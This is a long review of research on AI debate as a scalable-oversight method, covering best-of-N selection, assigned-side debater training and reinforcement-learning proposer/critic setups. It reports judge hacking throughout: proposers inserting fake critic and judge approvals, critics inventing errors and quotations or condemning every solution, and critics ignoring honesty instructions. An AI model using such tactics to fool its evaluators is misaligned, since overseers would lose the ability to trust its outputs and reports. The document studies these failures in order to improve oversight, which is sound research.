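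Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone had different effects on different tasks. On the programming problems, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right, which is judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. A judge's score can thus be a good or bad guide, depending on how well the judge can check the task.

Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised proposer accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs, which repaired the damage from judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. To check whether the gains came from using more computation, Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer working alone as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used, and debate still did better on programming and puzzles.

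On proofs, by contrast, rebuttals led the judge to approve more of them, but fewer were correct, and giving the proposer more thinking time worked better than debate. The team suggests that these tasks depend mostly on long stretches of unbroken reasoning. The rule against conceding may also have contributed, because a proposer with a faulty proof had to defend it. The judge could not run Lean, and a confident explanation of why a step works may be convincing even when the step fails.

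On all three tasks, proposer accuracy was about the same whether the critic was unselected or chose the best of ten critiques, and selecting the rebuttals had no detectable effect either. Results were similar on another 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. The team considers these results inconclusive because heavier selection uses fewer samples, which makes the estimates noisier. In some settings, the proposer was also close to the highest possible accuracy, so a better critic could add little.

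The unselected critic was stronger than its name suggests because each solution's value was an average over 50 critiques, which gives a steadier judgement than the single critique a judge would read in an ordinary debate. A follow-up comment under the post reported the effects of averaging and selection separately. Averaging over more critiques and rebuttals had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging ones had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

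### When a stronger critic helped

Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems. On those five, the critic could sometimes calculate an input that made the program fail, and selection favoured critiques that included one.

In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of moves the walker needs to visit every point. Sonnet 4.6 had guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), from the single example in the question, where N and M are both 2 and the answer is 20.

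The formula fails when N is 2 and M is 1, where two points are joined to the centre. The first move always reaches one of them and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other point from there takes three moves on average, so reaching both takes 5, but the formula gives 6. A weak critique tried this case, wrongly calculated 6 and concluded that the formula had matched by accident. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique also miscalculated, getting 4, but it declared the formula wrong and the score fell to zero.

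The answer 4 is also wrong, although Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The critique reached the right verdict through a faulty calculation and completely convinced the judge. Selection favored it for sounding like a refutation, and this time its verdict happened to be correct. The critic's rules also required it to attack correct programs, and a similar miscalculation could have led the judge to reject one of those.

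On another problem, critic selection lowered accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 could not find a failing input in any of its critiques, even the highest-ranked ones. In one of these, it works through two possible counterexamples, finds that the program handles both, and then asserts that some other input would break the program.

### Limits of selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training. The rank formula partly explains why. Drawing n times can multiply the chance of any particular output by at most n, while training has no such limit. Best-of-16 therefore produces a one-in-a-thousand argument at most 1.6% of the time, however much the judge would like it, and a pool of 50 critiques would contain it about 5% of the time.

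This matters most for the false side. Honesty training may have made a model's most effective lies very rare, in which case there would be almost none to select. The improvement that Khan's team measured in false-side speeches is a lower bound on how much the same model could improve if training made those lies common.

Best-of-N also cannot learn across questions. The Arcadia team is concerned about universal judge hacking, where a debater discovers a phrase or manner that raises the judge's score on every question. Best-of-N may select such a phrase each time it appears, but that doesn't make the model more likely to use it on the next question. Reinforcement learning would, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a case in which debaters trained this way did learn to exploit their judge. Evolving the instructions, as Reedi's team did, partly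 overcomes this limit of best-of-N, because the instructions can carry general tricks from one question to the next, such as the claims of authority that emerged in their work.

The Arcadia debaters also ran without reasoning, to save money. A critic that can't think privately starts listing flaws before checking whether they are real. It may raise two or three objections, find in front of the judge that they fail, and only then reach the true error, after the judge already has reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might gain more from selection, so the null result may not apply to reasoning models.

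The judge was restricted too, since it had to answer in one word without thinking. When the researchers let it reason on the programming problems and sampled it eight times per debate, its accuracy improved when the proposer argued without a critic but otherwise barely changed.

Arcadia's researchers give two reasons for thinking that selection is still strong enough to show where training would lead. It generally raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one step of reinforcement learning would, and in some settings judge hacking appeared when selecting from only ten solutions. They also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues on optimising models against imperfect scorers, which found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow a similar curve of accuracy against score, but that reinforcement learning goes further along it. If the same is true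 of debate, the direction of the curve is more informative than the accuracy at its end, though Arcadia's researchers caution that the correspondence is less clear with two players. Some of their curves for proposers facing a critic were beginning to bend downwards at the strongest selection they tried.

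## Training debaters on sides assigned to them

Selection gives only limited evidence of what training would do. Two projects, published in 2023 and 2024, trained debaters on assigned sides. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a co-author of both Michael's and Khan's studies, describes the basic method as using reinforcement learning to reward each debater according to the judge's confidence in its assigned answer.

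The reward doesn't depend on which answer is true. Suppose a judge finishes a debate about the sourdough starter 80% confident in day 5, the wrong answer. The debater defending day 5 gets a reward of 0.8 and its opponent gets 0.2. If the judge had been 80% confident in day 9, the rewards would have been reversed. Each debater defends the wrong answer half the time, so it practices misleading the judge as much as informing it. Conceding loses the debate, so training also makes concessions rarer.

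Training should therefore reduce the false-side shortfall, and judge accuracy then depends on whether the true side improves by more than the false side.

### Claude 2 debaters at Anthropic

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan reports fine-tuning Claude 2 debaters on 1,586 QuALITY questions and testing them on another 500. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, could not see the story each question was about. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds.

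Radhakrishnan first checked that prompted models could argue for wrong answers without refusing or becoming confused, and that best-of-N selection raised the models' ratings. In training, one model wrote the speeches for both sides. Its reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a logit of 2.0 and answer B a logit of 0.5, the speech for A received +1.5 and the speech for B received −1.5. Radhakrishnan also added a reward from a model that scores general text quality, but later found that training worked about as well without it.

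Ratings rose with training and with selection, and the two gains added up. The strongest debater combined both, and one of the printed debates shows how well it could defend a false answer. The question is where a man named Dan took his companion Blote in a flying machine, and the correct answer is a prison. The debater assigned "the time machine factory" quoted Dan finding a company called Time, Incorporated in a directory, and Blote deciding on arrival that this must be the assembly area. Software verified both quotations. The debater left out the barred door and Dan's remark that this was where people "do time". Its opponent quoted both, but the strict quotation checker marked that passage as unverified, so the judge had instructions not to trust the best evidence for the correct answer.

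In early runs, the debater also learned to always open its arguments for wrong answers by saying that the other choice might appear correct at first glance, but that a closer look favoured its own. This opening swayed the judge whatever the question was. The tactic stopped being a problem once Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers. A judge trained this way can learn that such an opening usually comes from the debater on the false side.

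The table compares the judge's accuracy during training with that of a "blind" judge, which had the same training but saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge's training steps | Judge reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures average over debaters of every strength, so the gain of 4.6 points comes from a better judge. Radhakrishnan found that accuracy did not depend strongly on the debaters' ratings. He suspects that the models were not yet capable enough, and calls the shortage of tasks and data the biggest bottleneck. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, though the judge with the most training handled these mismatches best.

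### A judge that does not trust a lone adviser

Arnesen and colleagues looked for the effect that Radhakrishnan had not found, and kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. They first corrected two faults in the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was overconfident, which makes for a poor reward signal, and it tended to agree with whoever was speaking, siding with a lone consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. A similar judge used by Khan's team agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, calls that judge far too exploitable because it made consultancy look worse than it had to.

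Arnesen's team fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from the earlier studies to reproduce the human judges' verdicts and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, so the judge was trained to imitate human judgment rather than to give correct answers. A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The fine-tuned judge came close to this when the researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name.

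### Supervised training and branching debates

The debater was a version of Llama-3-8B that could read a whole story. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Of these, 564 came from human debates and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo, which had picked each speech as the best of 32. Every debate contains speeches for both answers, so the model saw many examples of committed arguments for a false side. The researchers mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model would not lose that ability.

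The model then debated copies of itself. In each debate, the researchers made one side the target, and each time the target spoke, the model wrote two speeches instead of one. With two turns, this produces two openings, two follow-ups to each opening, and four complete debates for the judge to score. A follow-up's score is the judge's confidence in the target's answer at the end of its debate. An opening's score is the average over the two debates that contain it.

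Suppose the target is defending a wrong answer and loses all four debates.

| Opening | Judge's confidence after each follow-up | Opening's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.15 |

The four defeats still yield three comparisons. The first opening beats the second, and in each branch one follow-up beats the other. Because training compares each speech with another for the same side, the model can improve at defending a false answer even on questions where it never wins.

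Each round of training added 7,512 of these pairs, three for each side of 1,252 questions, so half of them taught the model to argue for a wrong answer. After the first round, the researchers collected new pairs from the improved model, added them to the old ones and trained again, starting from the supervised model.

### The preference-optimisation loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. It usually takes into account only which output won. Arnesen's team also had the judge's confidence, so they changed the method to use how much that confidence differed between the two outputs.

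Let x be everything the debater reads before it speaks, and y₀ and y₁ two speeches it might make. The probability that the model in training writes y is π_θ(y|x), and the probability that the starting model would have written it is π_ref(y|x). Then

P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) ] )

measures how strongly training has shifted the model towards y₀ and away from y₁. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The target for this quantity is

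P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁) ),

where r is a speech's score from the judge and γ, here 7, sets how much a difference in score matters. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = H(P, P_θ) − α π_θ(y_w|x).

H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The second term, with α = 0.005, slightly favours the better speech, y_w. Arnesen and colleagues print a plus sign before this term, but that would make the better speech less likely, contrary to their stated purpose.

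The scores of the two openings above differ by 0.20, so the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The model reaches it when the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's is about 16 times its starting value. For two follow-ups whose scores differ by 0.10, the target is about 0.67 and the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 4. Standard DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases, which no finite change can reach, so it would push as hard on a trivial difference as on a large one.

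The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence, or its log-odds, as the score. Models trained on these scores beat models trained with standard DPO, but won only 41% and 42% of their debates against a model trained on the confidence itself. Training on the confidence itself gives the same credit for raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 as from 0.7 to 0.8, so improving a weak defence of a false answer can earn as much as improving a strong defence of a true one.

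### Better debaters and more accurate verdicts

Arnesen's team tested models from different points in training on 433 QuALITY questions and calculated each one's win rate against an average opponent among them, with debaters swapping sides. This rate rose from 31% for the supervised model to 67% for the fully trained one, which won 82.5% of the debates between the two. When each model debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher for the fully trained model (p < 10⁻⁶), although its preference training did not use the correct answers.

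Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted the supervised consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's about half the time, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The researchers also gave the consultants' speeches to the judge in two stronger formats. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table shows judge accuracy, averaged over all stages of training. The last two columns separate the questions where the supervised debater chose the right answer when asked which it wanted to defend (66% of the time) from those where it chose the wrong one.

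| Format | All questions | Debater chose the right answer | Debater chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over an ordinary consultant comes from letting the judge compare two cases. Debate scores only two points higher than double consultancy, and almost all of that gain comes from questions where the debater would have chosen the wrong answer.

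Those questions also give evidence about sincere mistakes. If a debater's own view decided debates, the judge should have been wrong on most of those questions, but it was right on 65.7%. The evidence is weak, though, because a small model's choice may not reflect a belief. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 67% of the time, and all of its wrong choices would be guesses.

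Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on both groups of questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each). Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that debate might scale, since a gain on the easy questions alone would have suggested that debate works only on those.

### How the speeches changed

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised one. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first.

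One set of printed transcripts concerns a story about a man who plans to ask his girlfriend Linda either to live with him for a while or to marry him. Before debate training, Llama opened with "Ladies and gentlemen", quoted nothing and argued that Linda's fixation on punctuality showed she was not ready for marriage. After supervised training, it quoted the story but repeated the same sentences until it ran out of space. After preference training, the debater arguing for the temporary arrangement opened with the man's rehearsed request that Linda be "provisionally mine". The copy arguing for marriage found his private admission that his love for her went beyond a temporary arrangement.

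The researchers also checked whether the debaters had just learned the weaknesses of one judge. They had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models and compared the win rates with those from GPT-4-Turbo, the judge used in training. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the training judge. Having an opponent probably discourages such tricks, because an unsupported assertion looks weak beside a speech with evidence. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses that this comparison would miss.

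The increase in quoting might also explain why Arnesen's team found that accuracy rose and Radhakrishnan did not. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claude 2 may already have been using the available evidence, while the much smaller Llama still had to learn to do so. The two projects also used different judges and training methods, which could explain the different results instead.

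### What training did to the false side

Arnesen and colleagues do not report separate results for the true and false sides, but their consultancy figures allow a rough estimate. Judge accuracy there is the average of two rates: how often the judge accepts a right answer and how often it rejects a wrong one. The estimate assumes that accuracy was 68% both before and after preference training, since it showed no trend. If the judge accepted 36% of the supervised consultant's answers, it must have accepted about 54% of the right ones and 18% of the wrong ones. For the fully trained consultant, the figures are about 68% and 32%. By this estimate, training improved the consultant's defense of true and false answers by the same amount, so the judge's accuracy did not improve.

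In debates between copies of the same model, the false side's win rate fell by four percentage points as judge accuracy rose. The win rate could have fallen even if the model did not become worse at arguing for false answers. Suppose a story contains three useful quotations for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and each is worth 100 Elo points to a debater that uses it. If an untrained debater uses half of the value available to its side and a trained one uses all of it, training raises the false side from 50 points to 100 and the true side from 150 to 300, so the false side wins less often.

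| Debater on the true side | Debater on the false side | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 64% |
| Trained | Untrained | 81% |
| Untrained | Trained | 57% |
| Trained | Trained | 76% |

A trained debater defends the false answer better, lowering the judge's accuracy from 64% to 57% against an untrained opponent. Accuracy still rises when both sides are trained, because there is more evidence for the true answer to find, and tricks that work equally well for either answer cancel out. This explanation fits Arnesen's finding that debaters learned to quote more, but it depends on there being more evidence for the true answer. If the story contained many misleading quotations, the same training could lower accuracy.

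Debates between copies provide only the first and last rows of such a table, so they cannot show whether accuracy rose because training can improve true arguments more than false ones or because the model was still bad at arguing the false side. The middle rows would help distinguish these explanations. If they showed that training changed accuracy a great deal on the true side and hardly at all on the false side, even on questions with good misleading quotations, the model's weakness on the false side would be the likelier cause. The head-to-head win rates from Arnesen's team cannot replace these rows because they average the two sides. Radhakrishnan plotted separate ratings for the two sides but gives no figures for them.

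### Why rebuttals seemed not to matter

Arnesen's team found little evidence that refutation, which the 2018 proposal relied on, helped the judge. Judges were almost as accurate with double consultancy, where neither side could reply to the other, as they were with debate, and one turn of debate left them just as accurate as two. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues had earlier tested prompted debaters over as many as six rounds, their model judges did best after one or two, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became significantly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater on the false side becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on.

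The rebuttals may have been poor. In the transcript about Linda, the debater arguing for the temporary arrangement accused its opponent of using a quotation that was not in the story. The software had verified that quotation, and the debater then quoted the same sentence as the correct version. The judge may also have failed to use good rebuttals, and Arnesen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the same judge debates with rebuttals written by skilled people. The quotation checker may also have made rebuttals less useful, since it already exposes invented evidence.

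Training against an opponent still helped when the debaters could not answer each other. Arnesen's team trained separate models for debates with one speech per side, where debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge. The judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start, but in the second half of training it was more accurate with every model trained for debate than with any trained for consultancy. The difference was significant except in comparisons with the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore probably improved the opening speeches, because the debate models were trained on speeches that were compared with an opponent's.

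### How far the result extends

Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, but Llama-3-8B is much less capable than its judge, whose only disadvantage was not seeing the story. A weak debater may be unable to find the lies that would fool a strong judge, so the result provides little evidence about what a stronger model would learn from the same reward. The training was also modest, using two rounds of preference data and updating only a small set of added weights.

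All the questions came from QuALITY, and nothing like the quotation checker exists for checking each step of a long scientific argument. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in access to information may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability. They also warn of obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020, in which a debater on the false side makes a long, complicated argument and its opponent cannot briefly point out the error.

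Assigning sides has a further drawback when the goal is an assistant that answers users without a debate, as in the 2018 proposal. A model that spends half its training defending wrong answers learns to argue for whatever side it is given, and its reward never depends on choosing the right answer itself. Arnesen's team let a model choose a side only to sort the questions by difficulty, and they used the supervised model for this, so they did not measure whether preference training improved the model's choices. In more recent work, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model produces its own answers.

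## Training a proposer and a critic by reinforcement learning

In two projects published in 2026, researchers trained debaters without assigning them answers. A proposer wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker judge's verdicts determined the reward. The researchers measured success mainly by the proposer's accuracy, because after training a developer would use only the proposer's first response.

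### One model in two roles

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes from a Google DeepMind team that includes Kenton and some of his co-authors from 2024. In its main format, the proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a critique, and the judge decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. The team samples the judge's verdict eight times, and each player's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor. If six verdicts favor the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A single model learns both roles, with different instructions for each, and both players can think privately before they write.

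During training, the software picks a turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, has the model write several versions of the chosen turn, and continues from each version to a verdict. It updates the weights using only the versions of that turn. Arnesen's team branched its debates in a similar way, but assigned the debaters their answers.

In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran with prompted models, the critic could endorse a solution. Here the proposer can still argue for a correct solution, but a critic that endorses it earns nothing, even if it convinces the judge. Whenever the solution is correct, the critic therefore has to argue a false side to win, even though no experimenter assigned it one.

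The critic has to attack correct solutions more often as the proposer improves. A debater with an assigned side defends the wrong answer half the time, but a critic whose proposer is right 75% of the time has to attack a correct solution in three debates out of four. If the proposer became perfect, the critic would train only on attacking correct solutions.

Some algebra shows what each player gains. Let a be the proposer's accuracy, t the probability that the judge approves a correct solution after reading the critique, and f the probability that it approves a wrong one. The proposer's average reward is

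r = a·t + (1 − a)·f,

and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic can raise its reward by lowering f, which is what an overseer wants, or by lowering t, which means misleading the judge. When a is 0.75, a one-point fall in t earns the critic three times as much as a one-point fall in f. The proposer, for its part, gains t − f on average whenever it turns a wrong solution into a right one, so t − f is the strength of its incentive to be correct. The table uses invented rates, with a = 0.75.

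| Situation | Judge approves correct solutions (t) | Judge approves wrong solutions (f) | Incentive to be correct (t − f) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 82.5% |
| Proposer has learned to fool the judge | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 74% |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge often | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 54% |
| Critic wins nearly every debate | 3% | 1% | 0.02 | 27% |

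Judge accuracy falls more when the critic often fools the judge than when the proposer does. Yet the proposer has seven times as much to gain from being correct when the critic is the one fooling the judge. That incentive disappears only if the critic wins almost regardless of the solution.

### Critics that condemned every solution

In work that the DeepMind team describes as concurrent with its own, a smaller group trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the short format, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. In the longer format, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. The group compared both formats with consultancy, which has no critic, and with training on checked answers, which should give the highest accuracy training could reach.

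Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats led to higher final accuracy than consultancy and lower than training on checked answers, as the researchers had expected. When they used a second copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the four methods gave about the same accuracy. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, so a critic could help it little.

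The judge's verdicts became less reliable while the solutions improved. In the longer format with the weak judge, the verdicts' agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that this happened because critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or short of a proper proof without finding an error. In the longer format they also learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Critics facing the stronger judge developed the same habits, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

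This is judge hacking by the critic. The proposer could keep improving in spite of it because, by the algebra above, a proposer that usually loses still loses less often when it is right. The researchers interpret their result similarly and suggest that dishonest critiques may be tolerable if a developer only wants good solutions. That holds only while the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

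The gain over consultancy is weak evidence because the accuracy curves come from a single random seed and the group put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompt. The group also ran no control in which the critic spoke but was not trained, so it cannot tell whether training the critic helped. The DeepMind team adds that Qwen had nearly mastered MATH before training, and thinks this is why the group weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

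The evidence for judge hacking is stronger, since it appeared with both judges and has an obvious cause. The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, not for honesty, and it speaks last. The group suggests penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both players submit their final statements at the same time. It doubts that these fixes would last, because critics might find subtler tricks.

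### A harder test at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind team used a more capable model and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, as might happen when an older model supervises a newer one.

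The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The same model wrote solutions for the same judge, but with no critic. A third version got its rewards from a program that checked the final answer. Neither debate nor the baseline used the correct answers in training.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Then

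MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 68 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones is 83% accurate and has an MCC of 0.53. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, so that it approves all 75 correct solutions and 23 wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 77%, but the MCC falls to 0.25. The DeepMind team treats a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored.

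Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on checked answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

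The two-point difference is less certain than the paper's statistics imply. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 0.9987, but says this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The debate result also pools four runs with different word limits or instructions, and is compared with three baseline runs and a single run with checked answers.

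The team considers sustained accuracy more important than peak accuracy. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't tell when to stop training.

Slower training may account for part of the difference. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly should take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses, with or without a critic. A baseline trained at the same reduced pace would show how much this matters. The critic probably did contribute, because the solutions in the two conditions were so different.

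### How the lone proposer fooled the judge

One of the baseline's late solutions is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, numbered in order, and at lunch a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon.

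After its answer, the proposer added fake comments from a critic, who found no flaws, and the judge, who called the logic clean, though this run had no critic. The judge's printed verdict retraces the proposer's steps, including the mistaken assumption, and approves the answer. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

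Such tricks work on any question. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline fooled the judge sooner, and its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. This supports Arcadia Alignment's worry about universal judge hacking.

Proposers trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they did not develop the impersonation habit. Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic gave results similar to the baseline's or worse. Arcadia's researchers, by contrast, gained almost nothing from selecting better critiques. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer can learn to get around a fixed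 critic over many training steps but cannot do so under best-of-N selection.

### When a rebuttal helped

The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The judge's MCC then held up best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone and worst without a critic. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with a rebuttal under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with a critique alone under the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal didn't help under the normal judge.

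Earlier experiments had found that rebuttals helped little, so this is some of the best evidence for the value of the back-and-forth that the 2018 proposal relied on. It also suggests one reason for those null results, since a judge that can work out the answer alone gains little from hearing more argument.

Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and they put their claims in bold type and capitals. Proposers used similar tactics in their replies. In a milder exchange printed in the paper, the critic had found no error in a correct solution, so it urged the judge to look carefully at a routine calculus step. The proposer answered that the step was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer.

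### How training ended concessions

Earlier experimenters had told their debaters not to concede, but the DeepMind team told some of its critics to confirm correct solutions. In the prompt, the team called the critic an "Honest Broker" with a duty to the truth and described misleading the judge as a failure. In a second prompt, the team told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct. If the critic found no error, it was to show the judge which part most needed checking.

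Critics conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, and the two prompts led to the same behaviour. The reward of 1 − r had overridden the instruction to be honest. This is strong evidence that training can remove the most visible part of the false-side shortfall, because critics stopped conceding even when prompted to concede.

Training did not make the critics good at arguing false sides. They settled on two approaches. One was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or left unjustified, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble over the problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

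One printed problem asks for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. With y = log₂ x, the condition becomes (y − 6)(y + 2) = 0, so x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer got this right and separately ruled out x = 1, where the first term is zero. The critic claimed that this extra check contradicted the method. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

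The critic missed the argument that a skilled advocate for the false side would have started with. When x is 1/4, the three terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some textbooks do not count that as a geometric sequence because its ratio is zero. More than halfway through training, the critic was fully committed to its side but still argued it badly.

Another experiment bears on whether such critics could know that they were wrong. The team fixed the solutions, this time used the correct answers, and trained critics in two ways. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, so the model could tell them apart. Critics rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, and either problem would also hinder an honest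 critic.

### Whether the critic may lie

In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They write that a lying critic is playing its part correctly, because only the proposer's first response has to be right. Harsh criticism should make that response more reliable, since the proposer has to write one that withstands it.

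The team prefers debate mainly because rewarding a model for cheating during training may make it more willing to cheat elsewhere. But a critic that wins votes with invented errors is also rewarded for deception, and because the critic and proposer share weights, the same model will later answer users. The proposer's solutions showed no sign that the deception had spread, but accuracy on mathematics problems probably wouldn't reveal it. Training separate models for the two roles would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

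### Models told to mislead

The team then tested whether the rewards could overcome an instruction to deceive. It told the proposer to solve each problem privately, plant one subtle mistake that changed the final answer, and present the result as sincere. At first the proposer followed the instruction, but clumsily, as prompted debaters had. It made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed the deception with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

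In one early attempt, the proposer had to find the smallest whole number n for which n and the whole-number parts of its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different. It showed that its method found no solution, then answered 1024 anyway. The correct answer is 4096; 1024 fails because its seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. The judge reached the right verdict, but only after long, confused reasoning that included the claim that 1024 was the known answer to a competition problem.

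Later in training, these proposers ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, probably because correct solutions won more votes than lies, so giving up the lie was the easiest way to increase their reward. Their accuracy peaked at about the level of proposers with ordinary instructions, and a critic again protected the judge's performance. The experiment therefore shows that training removed the lying, but not how well the model could have lied if lying had been rewarded more.

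The team told the misleading critics to always lead the judge to the wrong verdict, by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. These critics also began badly, missing blatant errors or accepting faulty mathematics. With the weakened judge, they kept inventing arithmetic mistakes throughout training, and the judge believed them. The judge's performance suffered, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with ordinary critics.

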